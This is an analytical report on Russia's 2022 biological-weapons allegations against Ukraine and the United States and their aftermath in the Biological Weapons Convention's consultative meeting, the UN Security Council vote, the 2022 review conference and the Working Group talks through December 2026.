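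Russia's paper contains a more ordinary explanation for part of the Odesa collection. Some of the material came from Bioprom, a defunct company, and had been used to make diagnostic or immunological products. Inspectors from Ukraine's health ministry complained that the institute could not document the condition of its strains or why it needed so many tubes of the same ones. That suggests poor record-keeping, which is worrying where anthrax is involved but is not evidence of a weapon. The paper also contains mistakes. It dates the inspection report to February 2018 but the inspection to December 2018, and it describes a project called TAP-6 first as a study of swine fever and later as a study of glanders, a disease of horses.

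The UN Security Council's record shows that Nebenzia had introduced the drone charge at a meeting in May. He cited a letter in which "the Ukrainian side" asked the Turkish manufacturer Baykar Makina whether its Bayraktar drone could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, with a range of 300 kilometres. He added that Russian forces had detected three drones with 30-litre containers and sprayers in the Kherson region, but did not say that anyone had found a pathogen in them.

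Both accused governments rejected the charge, and Ukraine's delegate told the Security Council in October that her country had never developed, produced or stored biological weapons. The letter was an enquiry and does not show that Baykar supplied a sprayer or what Ukraine meant to put in one. The Convention bans delivery equipment only if it is designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

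On funding, Russia cited the 2005 agreement and a 2018 plan for technical assistance to Ukraine's defence ministry. The United States answered that Article X encourages such cooperation and that Russia had once taken part in similar work. Russia had also described migratory birds and bats as possible means of delivery. According to Quinn, the United States replied that the two bird projects collected data on avian diseases, as part of an international effort that the World Health Organization encouraged.

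The 2018 plan was Russia's most awkward document for Washington. Nebenzia had told the Council in March that the plan provided $32 million for four laboratories of the Ukrainian defence ministry, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement that its only engagement with Ukraine's military involved mobile diagnostic laboratories. But the recipients he named were the military's regional epidemiological departments, and the Convention allows armed forces to study and diagnose disease. Russia was also inconsistent about how many recipients were military. One of its papers counted 30 Ukrainian laboratories in 14 places, while the Russian Federation's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) described all 30 as defence ministry facilities.

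None of the three Russian papers mentions the ethnic theory. They also omit Slavic donors and the export of human serum, both of which Kirillov had emphasized in March. The third paper describes UP-8, the project that involved drawing soldiers' blood, only as a study of how two kinds of virus were spreading. The sessions were private, so a Russian delegate may have raised the theory aloud. But it was not one of the four issues that Lentzos identified, and Russia did not ask about it in the questions at the end of two of the papers.

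### How 90 states responded

The meeting drew 89 member states, less than half of the Convention's membership, and Syria, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Lentzos went through the participants' statements, working papers and press releases and sorted them by position.

| Position | Number | States or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a breach | 1 | Russia |
| Backed Russia's questions without alleging a breach | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
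| Rejected the charges | 42 | EU members, Norway, Switzerland |
| Took neither side but supported the Convention and its consultation procedure | 12 | Chile, South Africa |
| Stated no public position | 25 | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| Stood accused | 2 | Ukraine, United States |

The count may be slightly off because Zimbabwe signed a joint statement with Russia but is not listed as a participant in the advance version of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). An error of one or two would hardly matter. News reports often gave the result as 35 to 7, which Lentzos considers misleading because it implies that seven states endorsed Russia's accusation, when none did. Iran would not even sign the joint statement, which said that questions remained unresolved and called for follow-up.

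The final report nevertheless says that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. Consensus would have required Russia, Ukraine and the United States to agree, so its absence does not show that opinion was evenly divided. Zanders calls this requirement a fundamental flaw in the procedure, because neither the accuser nor the accused is likely to accept a finding against itself. He would let a large majority decide instead, but concedes that the vote would be a collective political judgement and would not establish the facts.

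Russia argued that the vast majority of its claims had gone unanswered. China, its most active supporter, submitted its own questions and said the United States had not fully answered Russia's. Some of Russia's questions were reasonable, such as why Ukraine had to send dangerous strains to the United States and why the two governments could keep results confidential. Russia had also proposed a new yearly declaration covering military biological work abroad, which Nebenzia said Washington had rejected.

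The United States doubted that Russia wanted answers. The American delegation complained that a Russian note sent in June, supposedly containing questions, consisted of assertions. Price added that during the meeting Russian diplomats had circulated a draft joint statement with their conclusions before the Americans and Ukrainians began their presentations. These complaints come from an accused party, but Zanders also observes that Russia kept adding new allegations, so no set of answers could have been complete.

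### The complaint to the Security Council

On 24 October Russia filed the first Article VI complaint in the Convention's history, along with a dossier of about 310 pages and a draft resolution. Lentzos says the evidence was the same as in Geneva. The draft would have set up a commission of all 15 Security Council members to investigate and report by 30 November, in time for the Convention's review conference, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which was not on the Council.

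Adedeji Ebo of the UN disarmament office told the Council on 27 October that Article VI gives no guidance on the type of investigation and that members had not agreed on any procedures, according to the United Nations summary. In April, Russia had proposed a group of experts to examine this gap, and some delegations had disagreed with the approach, the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported. Yet Russia's draft resolution did not say who would chair the commission, what it would do or how it would gather further evidence.

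The alleged ethnic weapon came up at that meeting mainly as a joke. Albania's ambassador, Ferit Hoxha, wondered how the deadly mosquitoes would tell Russians from Ukrainians.

Russia held two rounds of negotiations, on 26 and 31 October. Some members wanted a precise mandate and structure for the commission because it would set a precedent, but Russia put its original text to the vote, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and all ten non-permanent members abstained.

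A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and this one had two. It would have failed even if the three Western powers had abstained, so their votes against it did not count as vetoes. In *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (Arms Control Law, 2022), Zanders argues instead that the Council must have treated the matter as procedural, where permanent members have no veto, because the president announced that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". But that wording is equally true of a substantive draft with only two votes in favour, so the shortage of votes is the simpler explanation.

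### What the abstentions meant

The ten abstaining governments had different reasons, which most of them explained after the vote, according to the UN Security Council's record of 2 November. Mexico said the Council should not rule out acting on an Article VI complaint merely because it had never done so. But it found that Russia had not produced credible evidence, and it thought 28 days was far too short to set up a commission, investigate and report. It also objected that Russia would be both judge and party. Mexico contrasted the draft with the 1999 resolution that set up a UN inspection commission for Iraq and spelled out its mandate in great detail.

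Norway abstained, but its position was closer to that of the states that voted against. Its delegate said that Russia had not acted in good faith and that Russia's documents pointed to legitimate peaceful cooperation. She said Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent and to protect future complaints made in good faith.

India took no position on the evidence. It said the parties should settle such matters through consultation and cooperation, defended peaceful biological work, and called for a binding protocol with a verification mechanism.

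The record does not quite support Lentzos's conclusion that 13 Council members thought the allegations lacked evidence. Albania, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway said that Russia had not met the requirements for an investigation, and Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case". India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates did not judge the evidence. Gabon had called for an independent inquiry on 27 October and did not explain its abstention. Including the three that voted against, eight or nine governments found the case inadequate, depending on whether Ghana is counted. Four others declined to support the investigation but did not say that the charges were baseless.

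### Legal questions left open

Under Article VI, a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", but the article does not specify how strong the evidence must be. In the Council, Mexico asked for credible evidence, Norway for "probable cause" and Ghana for a prima facie case, meaning one that would stand unless rebutted.

Zanders proposes that members bar any complaint based on evidence that another formal body has already found inconclusive or insufficient. This rule would have stopped Russia from submitting the Geneva papers again. It could also stop a genuine complaint, because a government that was making biological weapons could refuse to join a consensus at a consultative meeting and then point out that the meeting had been inconclusive.

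Russia could draft and table its own resolution because, unlike most members of the Convention, it sits on the Council. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that the complainant had written the text. Zanders adds that Russia asked the Council to consider the draft resolution rather than the complaint, so in his view the Council never took up the complaint. The Convention does not specify whether a complainant may propose the terms of an investigation or help carry it out.

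UN investigators would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter its territory, including the parts that Russia occupied, and any samples from laboratories under Russian control could have been disputed. Norway stressed the value of the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating biological weapons, which is not subject to the Council's veto. However, that mechanism covers the alleged use of such weapons, and Russia's complaint was mostly about their development.

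After the vote, the Russian delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said his country still expected answers and would continue its efforts at the review conference, due to open in Geneva on 28 November.

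## What happened to the Convention afterwards (November 2022 to December 2026)

Russia pursued its charges at the Convention's ninth review conference, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Members agreed on two of the three usual parts of the final document, the record of the proceedings and the decisions about future work, but not on the final declaration, which reviews the treaty article by article. They also created a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, which put verification back on the agenda 21 years after the protocol talks collapsed.

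### How members lost the final declaration

At the start of the conference, Russia left the Eastern European Group and declared itself a regional group of one. It complained that a member of the group, which it did not name, had blocked its candidates for conference posts. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Russia said the move set no precedent and applied only to the Convention. The change had little practical effect, since member states continued to fill posts through the three older groups.

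In *The Ninth BWC Review Conference*, a series of daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, Guthrie (2022) describes a tense opening debate. Russia interrupted Ukraine's statement with four points of order. NATO then had to break off its statement when Russia objected.

Zanders holds that the conference failed to adopt the article-by-article review because Russia blocked any mention of the 2022 proceedings. On 12 December Russia stopped the Committee of the Whole, which had reviewed the treaty article by article, from attaching the draft review to its report. On the last morning the conference president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, asked whether members could accept the declaration and review. After many minutes of silence Russia said it could not, according to Guthrie (2023) in *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections*, which reports no reason for the refusal.

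Zanders's explanation of the motive is harder to confirm. Many delegations wanted a purely factual account of the consultative meeting, modelled on a paragraph in that year's UN General Assembly resolution on the Convention. The paragraph recorded that Russia had asked for the meeting and presented its questions, that Ukraine and the United States had responded, and that members had not reached consensus. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 7 December, so Russia could evidently accept a neutral mention of the meeting in a General Assembly text.

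Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, report that Russia went further in Geneva, seeking language stressing that more investigation was needed and that the American and Ukrainian answers were inadequate. The dispute was therefore about how to describe the 2022 proceedings. Russia may have rejected a neutral account because it could not get a favourable one, which would partly reconcile Zanders's version with Mackby and Katakam's.

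Russia's delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, instead blamed the loss of the declaration on a single country, presumably the United States, and complained about foreign military agencies working with pathogens near Russia's border. The American delegate, Kenneth Ward, replied that "lies, hatred, and warmongering" drove Putin's government, and his delegation then walked out.

The review might have failed even without this dispute. A day before it ended, Guthrie could not see how members would settle the draft's many other disagreements in time. But the allegations made Article VI especially difficult. *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2023) found no likely common ground on it, because only Russia's closest allies had supported the substance of its charges.

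The lost declaration had some legal importance. Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, but the fourth review conference declared in 1996 that it does so implicitly. Every later conference repeated this until 2022. Nothing suggests that members abandoned the understanding, but they missed the chance to reaffirm it during a war in which one of them was accusing another of preparing such weapons.

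### The Working Group and its objectors

Members gave the Working Group 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its seven topics include verification, yearly declarations and national laws. Members also asked it to recommend how to set up two permanent bodies, one to advise them on new science and the other to promote cooperation and assistance under Article X. Like the review conference, the group decides by consensus.

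The first serious attempt to produce a result came in December 2024, when many governments wanted to call a special conference in 2025 to set up the two bodies. Russia stopped the plan on the second-to-last evening of the session by putting forward its own interpretation of the group's mandate (Guthrie, 2025, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*). According to Guthrie (2024), Bencini, who had presided over the conference that agreed the mandate, disputed Russia's interpretation. The United States and 38 other governments also disputed it in a joint paper.

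Britain, speaking also for the United States, acknowledged that the depositaries would have to convene a special conference if a majority of members asked for one. France prepared a declaration for them to sign. But a majority could have done little more than convene the conference, because special conferences also adopt their results by consensus. Guthrie does not connect Russia's objection with the Ukrainian laboratories.

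The yearly meetings of member states in 2023 and 2024 held no substantive discussions. In December 2025 the Working Group missed its target date and carried on into 2026, Guthrie (2025) reported. That month Russia also refused to let the UN webcast informal consultations, which Meyer had suggested as a way for Belgian experts who had gone home to follow the talks. (Frederico Meyer of Brazil chairs the group.)

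The group added a session in February 2026. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the agreed share of the draft report rose that week from about 60% to 75%. Meyer firmly rejected a Russian suggestion that delegates were only on a "first reading" and warned that the remaining passages might be the most difficult. Guthrie concluded that "just a few delegations" were holding up progress.

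By the end of the next session, on 21 August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally in the full meeting or informally in smaller consultations. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate more closely in international forums, including on the Convention.

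The 93.5% figure overstates how close the group was to finishing. It measures the share of text agreed, and delegations can go back on any agreed paragraph if they do not accept the whole report. On the first day in August, some had already refused to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted informally in consultations, and Meyer asked what the point was of sending delegates to consultations.

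### Russia's proposal on laboratories abroad

At the 2022 review conference, Russia also drew on its allegations to propose that members' yearly declarations include laboratories that their armed forces fund abroad. This was the only substantive suggestion in the opening debate for changing the content of the declarations, and some delegations opposed it.

The idea has merit whatever one thinks of the allegations, because it could bring laboratories that the Pentagon funds abroad into the American declarations and would also apply to Russia's activities abroad. But a government hiding a weapons laboratory could leave it out of its declaration. By 2026 Guthrie was describing the proposal as one about overseas military laboratories, and a form limited to those might also miss civilian laboratories that Ukraine owned and the Pentagon only paid to equip.

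The Working Group came to argue over whether the report should list past proposals. In February, some delegations said it should list both the proposed changes to the declarations and the proposed voluntary transparency measures, or neither. In August, Russia pressed for a statement that members should consider proposals already made. A Peruvian facilitator drafted a paragraph to balance the two kinds of proposal, but Iran and the United States asked for more time to study it.

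Members accepted an updated version that afternoon, completing the section on declarations. They did not adopt Russia's new form by doing so, but the part of the report most shaped by the dispute over Ukraine was no longer delaying the text.

### What else held it up

The oldest remaining dispute is about trade. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries argue that sanctions and refused export licences violate Article X, because they deny members materials and equipment for peaceful biology. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could help someone make a weapon. Guthrie called this probably the hardest issue before the Working Group, and said governments had held opposing views for decades.

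Iran did a good deal of damage at the 2022 conference. Two days before the end, it rejected most of the proposals for future work, and when Guthrie asked why, its delegation cited sanctions. The draft would have created the science and cooperation bodies immediately. Iran had also struck out the substantive parts of the final document in 2016, long before Russia brought its case about Ukraine, so the Convention was already prone to deadlock.

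Money is another obstacle, even though the sums are small. The Convention's annual budget was about $1.8 million at the time of the conference, and Mackby and Katakam note that almost two-thirds of members paid less than $1,000 in 2021. Some still paid late or not at all. The Working Group wants a fund for cooperation projects, financed by voluntary contributions. In August only the United States objected to accepting money from donors other than member states, such as the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

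The US position on verification has also changed. In late 2021 the United States proposed a process to examine compliance, which could have led to talks on verification, and at the review conference it spoke favourably of verification measures for the first time in many years. In February 2026 it wanted talks to focus on Articles I and II, which cover the ban on weapons and the destruction of stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X. In August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Other governments reply that no verification system can work unless it is binding.

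President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Guthrie's accounts of the verification talks in February and August 2026 mention no such American proposal.

The United States therefore bears more responsibility for the slow progress than Guthrie's remark about two objectors suggests. In August it was also the only delegation that did not join a consensus on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. Iran and Russia may have obstructed more persistently, but their objections do not account for all the unsettled text.

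Membership of the treaty grew despite the allegations, from 184 when the review conference opened to 189 in May 2025. By the opening day of the conference, members had submitted 95 declarations for 2022, already a record for a single year. These are crude measures of trust, since a government can submit a declaration and still suspect its neighbours. The allegations did the clearest damage at the 2022 conference, where they used up time and goodwill and helped prevent agreement on the conference's declaration. The later delays have several causes, most of which predate the war.

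### The American release of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced what she called new evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. In her office's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused politicians, health officials and members of the Biden administration's national security team of lying about the laboratories' existence. The release also says that some of the laboratories had done dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

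The figure for Ukraine, "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported", comes from slides that her office published with the release (ODNI 2026). This was already public, because the Pentagon had published a figure of 46 sites in March 2022. One slide gives a total cost of about $9.3 million for four of the laboratories and names the contractors. It cites an embassy website for the status of two of these laboratories' permits to handle pathogens. Three of the slides are marked "U" for unclassified.

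In 2022, American officials had denied that the United States owned the laboratories or made weapons in them. Nothing in the text of the release or the slides contradicts that, and neither contains an accusation that the United States breached the Convention.

Neither document alleges an ethnic weapon or mentions Slavs or the export of human samples. The only genetic research they describe is by a Ukrainian scientist whom the United States paid to study the genomes of avian flu and other viruses. The release refers to clinical trials at overseas laboratories that raised ethical and security concerns, but does not say where they took place or what they tested.

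Some of the slides' language could easily mislead. One has a heading about a "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry". BW stands for biological weapons, but the Convention permits defensive work. Another, about intelligence analysts' concerns, includes a Russian accusation, not an American finding, that the United States had done weapons work in a basement laboratory.

A third slide lists pathogens including anthrax, plague, Ebola, Marburg and Lassa, without giving the laboratory that held them or the quantities. Russia's own 2022 list of the strains in Odesa included anthrax but none of the other four.

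The most useful information in the release is about safety. American intelligence agencies had warned that one US-funded laboratory in Ukraine probably housed dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack, seizure or damage. Their warning is a good reason to ask what the laboratories stored and how well they protected it, though the agencies were worried about what Russia might do.

Ukraine issued a denial, and critics objected that two of the slides had come from a Russian briefing. If so, those two are not independent American support for Russia's case. Alexei Rtishchev, who had succeeded Kirillov, nevertheless used the release on 19 June to support the Russian charges. The release confirms that the United States paid for laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington had already acknowledged, but it adds nothing to Kirillov's claim about ethnic targeting.

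Russia had continued to press its allegations in the meantime. In 2023 it sent members the findings of its parliamentary inquiry. In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said that the concerns Russia had raised at the consultative meeting, in the Security Council and in later Convention meetings had received no response and "remain open". But governments have not held another formal consultative meeting since 2022, and Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session mention neither Gabbard's release nor any new Russian complaint.

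### The last session

The Working Group's tenth and final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the remaining text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in a video message that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop.

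The yearly meeting of member states, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the tenth review conference, in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put the group's decisions into effect immediately, because members might otherwise have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

Bencini warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" if the group failed to agree. Guthrie doubts that many governments would commit another four years to a similar effort if it did. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it has no equivalent of Article X, the part of the Convention that many developing countries value most.
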